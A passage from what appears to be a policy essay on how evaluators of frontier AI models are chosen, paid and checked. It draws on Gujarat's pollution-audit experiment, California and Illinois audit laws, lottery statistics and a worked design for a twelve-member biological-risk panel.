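The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory in the treatment group got all of them. Reports were already more honest in the first year, before the accuracy bonuses, so the bonuses can't be the full explanation. Reported pollution then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began, which suggests they helped, although this comparison over time wasn't randomised. Tentative evidence also suggests that the repeat visits made auditors more careful. No evidence isolates the effect of random assignment, and Duflo and colleagues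 argue that it would not be enough without adequate pay. A randomly assigned auditor could still skip the measurements if the fee was low, or take a bribe if nobody checked the work.

Research on credit ratings, which Duflo and colleagues cite, gives some support to changing who pays assessors. It compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

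When a third party assigns the assessor, the company no longer decides whom to invite. In Gujarat, this nearly doubled the price of an audit, not counting the cost of the repeat visits. An AI developer could still game the arrangement by lobbying over who gets a licence, hiring the assessor's staff afterwards, or giving an unwelcome assessor as little access as the rules allow.

The repeat visits used in Gujarat are the hardest part to copy in an AI assessment. A second team can rerun a virology test or regrade a set of answers, but nobody can measure whether a model's help is "significant" the way a laboratory measures sulphur dioxide. Gujarat's results therefore apply well to the parts of an assessment that a second team can repeat, and less well to the final judgement of significance.

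### The other nine procedures

| Procedure | Filter it acts on | Main cost | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | Who gets an invitation | Time spent screening applicants | Campaigners get their supporters to apply, or organisers pass over applicants they dislike |
| Several independent nominators | Who gets an invitation | Delay, and nominees chosen as favours | Pick nominators from the same network |
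| Quotas by field | Who gets an invitation | Weaker candidates where experts are scarce | Choose a sympathetic member of each field |
| Lottery among qualified people | Who gets an invitation | The best candidate may miss out | Narrow the list first, or redraw |
| Recusal, or discussion without a vote | Whose judgement counts | Fewer informed votes | Apply the rule only to critics |
| Fixed terms | Who stays | Lost experience | Renew friendly members |
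| Several evaluators on one question | Whose judgement counts | Duplicated work | Choose evaluators who use the same methods |
| Pay and legal protection | Who accepts and who stays | Money | Make the next contract depend on the verdict |
| Published dissent | Whose judgement counts | Less candour, and a risk to secrets | Press dissenters to soften their text |

An open call reaches people the organisers have never heard of, but the organisers still choose among the applicants. Reading the 2,600 applications for the UN's AI panel at 20 minutes each would take one person about five months. Open calls can also introduce bias if worried experts are more likely to volunteer, as the 272-expert Delphi study's organisers suspected.

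Having several nominators prevents one person from choosing a whole panel. Who gets to nominate can become a political issue, as it did with California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. The June version created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI auditors and let the governor appoint five of the seven, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). The advocacy group Encode asked for the legislature to have a meaningful share of the appointments, and the bill's author agreed to give one to the Speaker of the Assembly and one to the Senate Rules Committee. But more nominators add variety only if they would choose different people. OpenAI and Anthropic chose their outside evaluators separately, and both picked METR.

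The same commission reserved seats by interest, with two for businesses that develop or use AI and one each for academia, civil society and workers. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not understand every field that uses AI, from healthcare to cybersecurity. The objection has merit, even though the Chamber's members may have an interest in weaker regulation. The committee suggested specialist working groups as one solution.

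The main argument for quotas by field on technical panels is that they help in the search for unknown dangers, where a missing specialist matters most. But if a quota reserves only one seat for a chemist, that person's quirks become the panel's view of chemistry. A panel with only one of Anthropic's three chemists could have heard that the model was an expert or that it was nearly useless, depending on which one it had.

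### How much can a lottery do?

A lottery among qualified people prevents organisers from choosing members for their opinions. It does not make each panel representative. Suppose 60% of qualified experts think a model has crossed a danger threshold, and organisers draw seven of them at random from a large pool. The chance that most of the panel thinks it has not is

Σ C(7, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁷⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 3,

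where k is the number of members who think it has. This comes to about 29%. A panel of 25 would contradict the profession's majority about 15% of the time. Getting the figure below 5% would take nearly 70 members, probably more than any government could recruit and clear to see an unreleased model.

The evidence from randomly drawn panels of doctors and appeal judges fits this, since their verdicts still depended partly on who was drawn. These differences average out over thousands of appeals, but a company deciding whether to release one model may consult only one panel.

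Organisers can also cheat by redrawing in private. With the 60% majority above, an organiser who wanted a reassuring panel of seven would have about a 50% chance of getting one within two draws, and about a 64% chance within three. To prevent this, organisers need to commit to the list and the method beforehand and let someone else check the result.

Drawing worried and unworried candidates separately would remove much of the luck. It would also give candidates a reason to misstate their opinions, because claiming to belong to the smaller group might improve their chance of a seat.

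### Recusal and fixed terms

Members with a conflict of interest can leave the room, or stay for the discussion and not vote. Letting them speak is usually better when experts are scarce, since the grant reviewers Danielle Li studied judged work in their own area more accurately as well as more favourably. But a persuasive member can influence the result without voting. Barring conflicted members from voting may also have little effect on the final count, as was the case on American drug committees.

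Recusal rules have to specify which ties disqualify an assessor. California's AB 1405, the companion law to SB 813, sets up a registry of AI auditors. According to a summary by CalMatters Digital Democracy, a legislative database, one version would bar registered auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with a company while auditing it. If METR's study of Anthropic had been an audit under that rule, the team member who was discussing a job with Anthropic could not have worked on it. The ban would end with the audit, so an auditor could apply for a job at the company soon afterwards.

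Fixed terms are meant to stop assessors from becoming too attached to the people they assess, but Gujarat's three-year limit shows how little they can achieve alone. An auditor who had to leave one factory still needed to find another, and a reputation for leniency helped. In 2002, three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of companies' auditors, but Congress did not adopt it.

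Renewable terms weaken the protection further, because members who want to stay have a reason to please whoever reappoints them. The EU's scientific panel has renewable two-year terms, and the June version of SB 813 allowed reappointment after four years. A single long term avoids this problem, but members then have to leave after they have learned how a developer's systems work, and they could be difficult to replace in a field this small.

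### Second opinions, pay and dissent

Asking two teams the same question protects against one team's bad luck or bad judgement, but it takes more time from scarce experts. METR's autumn study of Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks. A full second study would double that, but a second team that used the Gujarat colleges' approach of repeating a random fifth of the work might add only about 5.5 person-weeks.

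Rechecking a random sample of findings is much more likely to expose repeated bias than a single biased finding. Suppose an evaluator makes 50 findings and skews 10 of them to please the company. If a second team rechecks 10 at random, it has about a 92% chance of including at least one skewed finding. If the evaluator skews only the most important finding, the chance falls to 20%. It makes sense to always recheck the few findings that decide the verdict and to sample the rest.

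Pay and legal protection can persuade people to join a panel when they would otherwise refuse, and persuade others to stay. They can reduce the bias from refusals even if the same opinions still make people more likely to join. In the earlier example of 100 experts, the panel's average was 15.5%, compared with 11% for the whole field. If better terms raised the two groups' acceptance rates from 30% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the panel's average would fall to 12.8%. If the terms attracted only worried people, however, the panel would become less representative.

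A fee from the company under assessment can create a new problem, because the assessor then depends on that company for its next fee. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her that they must be careful because they want companies "to let us back in". If a central fund paid instead, assessors would not need to win their next fee from the company, but they would still need access, unless the company also had to admit whoever the fund sent.

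Publishing dissent lets readers see warnings that an average would hide. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI panels are more accurate when members know their dissent will be published. It could make them more careful, or reluctant to disagree with a powerful developer under their own names. Publishing the reasons without the names would reduce that reluctance, though on a small panel colleagues would probably guess who wrote them.

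### A twelve-person panel on biological danger

Suppose a government body wants twelve people to judge whether an unreleased model can replace the world-leading specialists needed for a novel biological weapon. Before it knows who the candidates are, the body writes down what would count as crossing that threshold, how it will combine the members' estimates and what will follow from each verdict, so that it can't choose rules to suit the candidates.

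It then limits the pool to people with five years of relevant work in one of five fields. A doctorate isn't required, because an experienced technician may know better than a professor where a procedure tends to fail. An open call and five nominators, including a public health agency and a national academy, produce 240 candidates, of whom 150 meet the standard.

Thirty of those people hold shares in an AI developer or have worked for one in the past four years. They may answer the panel's questions but can't vote. The body invites the other 120. It offers them $1,500 a day from a fund that all developers pay into, and promises to cover their legal costs if a developer sues. Forty-eight accept, and 36 of them pass the security checks.

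The body also asks everyone who declines for one anonymous estimate of the risk, which takes a minute and gives some information about people whose views usually go unrecorded. If the median estimate is 15% among those who accept and 3% among those who decline, readers know that the volunteers are more worried than the rest, although some of those who decline will ignore this question too.

| Field | Seats | Cleared candidates |
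|---|---|---|
| Virology and microbiology | 4 | 14 |
| Large-scale biological production | 2 | 3 |
| Biosecurity and the study of attackers | 2 | 7 |
| Testing AI models | 2 | 8 |
| Statistics and forecasting | 2 | 4 |

A lottery fills the seats in each field and picks four reserves. The body announces in advance that it will use the winning numbers from a particular state lottery draw. Because the candidates' names are secret, it first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a name. An inspector with clearance can later confirm that the body used the original list.

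The second row shows the shortage of specialists. With three candidates for two seats, the draw leaves little to chance, and a developer that hired one of the three would determine who sat on the panel. If it hired two, the body would have to leave a seat empty and say so, because filling it with another virologist would hide the shortage.

The developer can object to a member only on stated security grounds, and the government body decides whether to uphold the objection. All twelve members see the test scores, but only the six laboratory specialists see the most dangerous details, so the other six depend on what the specialists tell them. To reduce that dependence, two specialists summarise the details separately before discussing them.

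The members privately write down their estimates and reasons, discuss them, and estimate again. Suppose ten of the final estimates fall between 1% and 20%, and two are 50% and 60%. Under the rules the body wrote at the start, any estimate of at least 50% requires the four reserves to study the evidence without seeing the panel's answers. The two dissenters write their own public statement and put their full argument in a secret annex. Security officials may remove dangerous details from the public statement, but they can't change its conclusion.

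If the members work for ten days and the reserves for two, the fees come to $192,000, before staff and security costs. Time may be a greater difficulty than cost, because Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5.5 only three weeks after Mythos 5.1, and security checks could easily take longer than that. The body would need to clear its 36 candidates in advance and draw a new panel for each model. Even then, an average of four or five members of one panel would also sit on the next.

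### What a report should say about its assessors

The STREAM reporting standard already covers the number, qualifications and recruitment of participants. For panels that work in rounds, RAND's 2023 tool for appraising Delphi studies adds procedural questions, such as how members received feedback and how the organisers defined consensus. To judge how far selection affected a verdict, readers also need to know about those who did not take part and about who could exclude them. The table shows what the twelve-person panel could publish.

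| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who defined the pool, and how | The government body; five years' relevant work in one of five fields |
| Numbers at each stage | 240 named, 150 qualified, 120 invited, 48 accepted, 36 cleared, 12 drawn, 12 finished |
| Objections from the developer | One, which the government body rejected |
| Members' backgrounds | Totals by field, type of employer and country |
| Ties, including donors, friends and job talks | Two members have close friends at the developer |
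| Pay | $1,500 a day from a fund that all developers pay into |
| Opinions before the work began | Median of 15% among those who accepted and 3% among those who declined |
| Evidence that some members could not see | Laboratory details, which six of the twelve saw |
| Final estimates | All twelve figures, without names |
| How the estimates became a verdict | The rule, with the date on which the body adopted it |
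| Dissent | The dissenters' statement in full |
| Changes to the text | Two passages that security officials removed, with the reason |

Some details about the panel's members have to stay general. Publishing the names of people who have studied how to make a dangerous pathogen could put them at risk. Listing each member's field beside their estimate would let anyone who knew the area identify the two production specialists. The names could go to a legislative committee or an inspector, who could check them against the public totals.

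Illinois has written part of this into law. WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's AI Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to the Californian committee's analysis of the bill, audit reports must list the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages those conflicts, and describe the methods used and the information reviewed. The lead auditor must sign the report. State officials can get the full version, but developers have to publish only high-level summaries, so the public may never learn who the auditors were.

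### Who would choose the auditors?

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 asks companies to embed several evaluation organisations and encourage them to say where they disagree with one another or with company staff. It also asks companies to let evaluators communicate directly with the board and to give them the same level of access as highly privileged employees. Under its terms, companies could redact material only for a limited time and only to protect specified interests such as privacy and security. These are good terms, and they cover pay, protection and dissent better than current schemes do.

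However, the AI Evaluator Forum does not ask companies to stop choosing their evaluators. A company could also meet the Forum's call for several organisations "across a range of priority risk areas" by using one evaluator for biology and another for cyberattack. That would broaden the expertise but provide no second opinion on either subject. OpenAI's four embedded assessors similarly have separate assignments.

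Most current audit proposals also let the company choose its auditor. The Illinois law requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework, so a company could pass while its model remained dangerous. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would require audits twice a year by a licensed auditor, who would also judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were adequate. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 would require developers to engage a qualified evaluator, who would publish a review of the company's risk report. It suggests that government provide or arrange pooled funding to pay evaluators, but developers would still choose them.

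This looks like the system in Gujarat before the experiment, when the state certified pollution auditors and could strike them off, but let each factory hire its own. An AI evaluator with a public reputation has more to lose from a false report than an obscure pollution auditor does, so the comparison isn't exact. But a licence mainly shows that an assessor is competent, and competent auditors in Gujarat filed false reports when the factories they audited were paying them.

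California may go further. Recommendations published on 18 November would make independent testing compulsory and let the state order an emergency shutdown (Johnson, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the testing should cover training, development and deployment, to standards set by the state, but its summary doesn't say who would choose the testers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

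Newsom's order convened four outside experts to advise on those recommendations: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Their published biographies emphasise technology, law, government and social science, which suits the task of designing oversight, but none mentions biology or cyberattack. Reich had also signed the evaluators' letter. Readers of the recommendations should know this, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

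The practical objection to compulsory audits is that too few auditors exist. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" when they opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. Random assignment would make a shortage more harmful, because a developer that could have hired a strong evaluator might be assigned a weak one. A state could reduce this risk by licensing evaluators for particular subjects and drawing only from those with the right skills. If only two evaluators qualified in biology, they could take turns, and each could check a sample of the other's work.

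California could also test the arrangement before requiring it for all audits. The state would assign the auditor and pay from a common fund for a randomly chosen half of audits, while developers would choose and pay their own auditors for the rest, as they do now. A separate team would repeat a fifth of the tests in each group. With perhaps a few dozen audits a year, the trial would reliably detect only a large difference, such as the one found in Gujarat.
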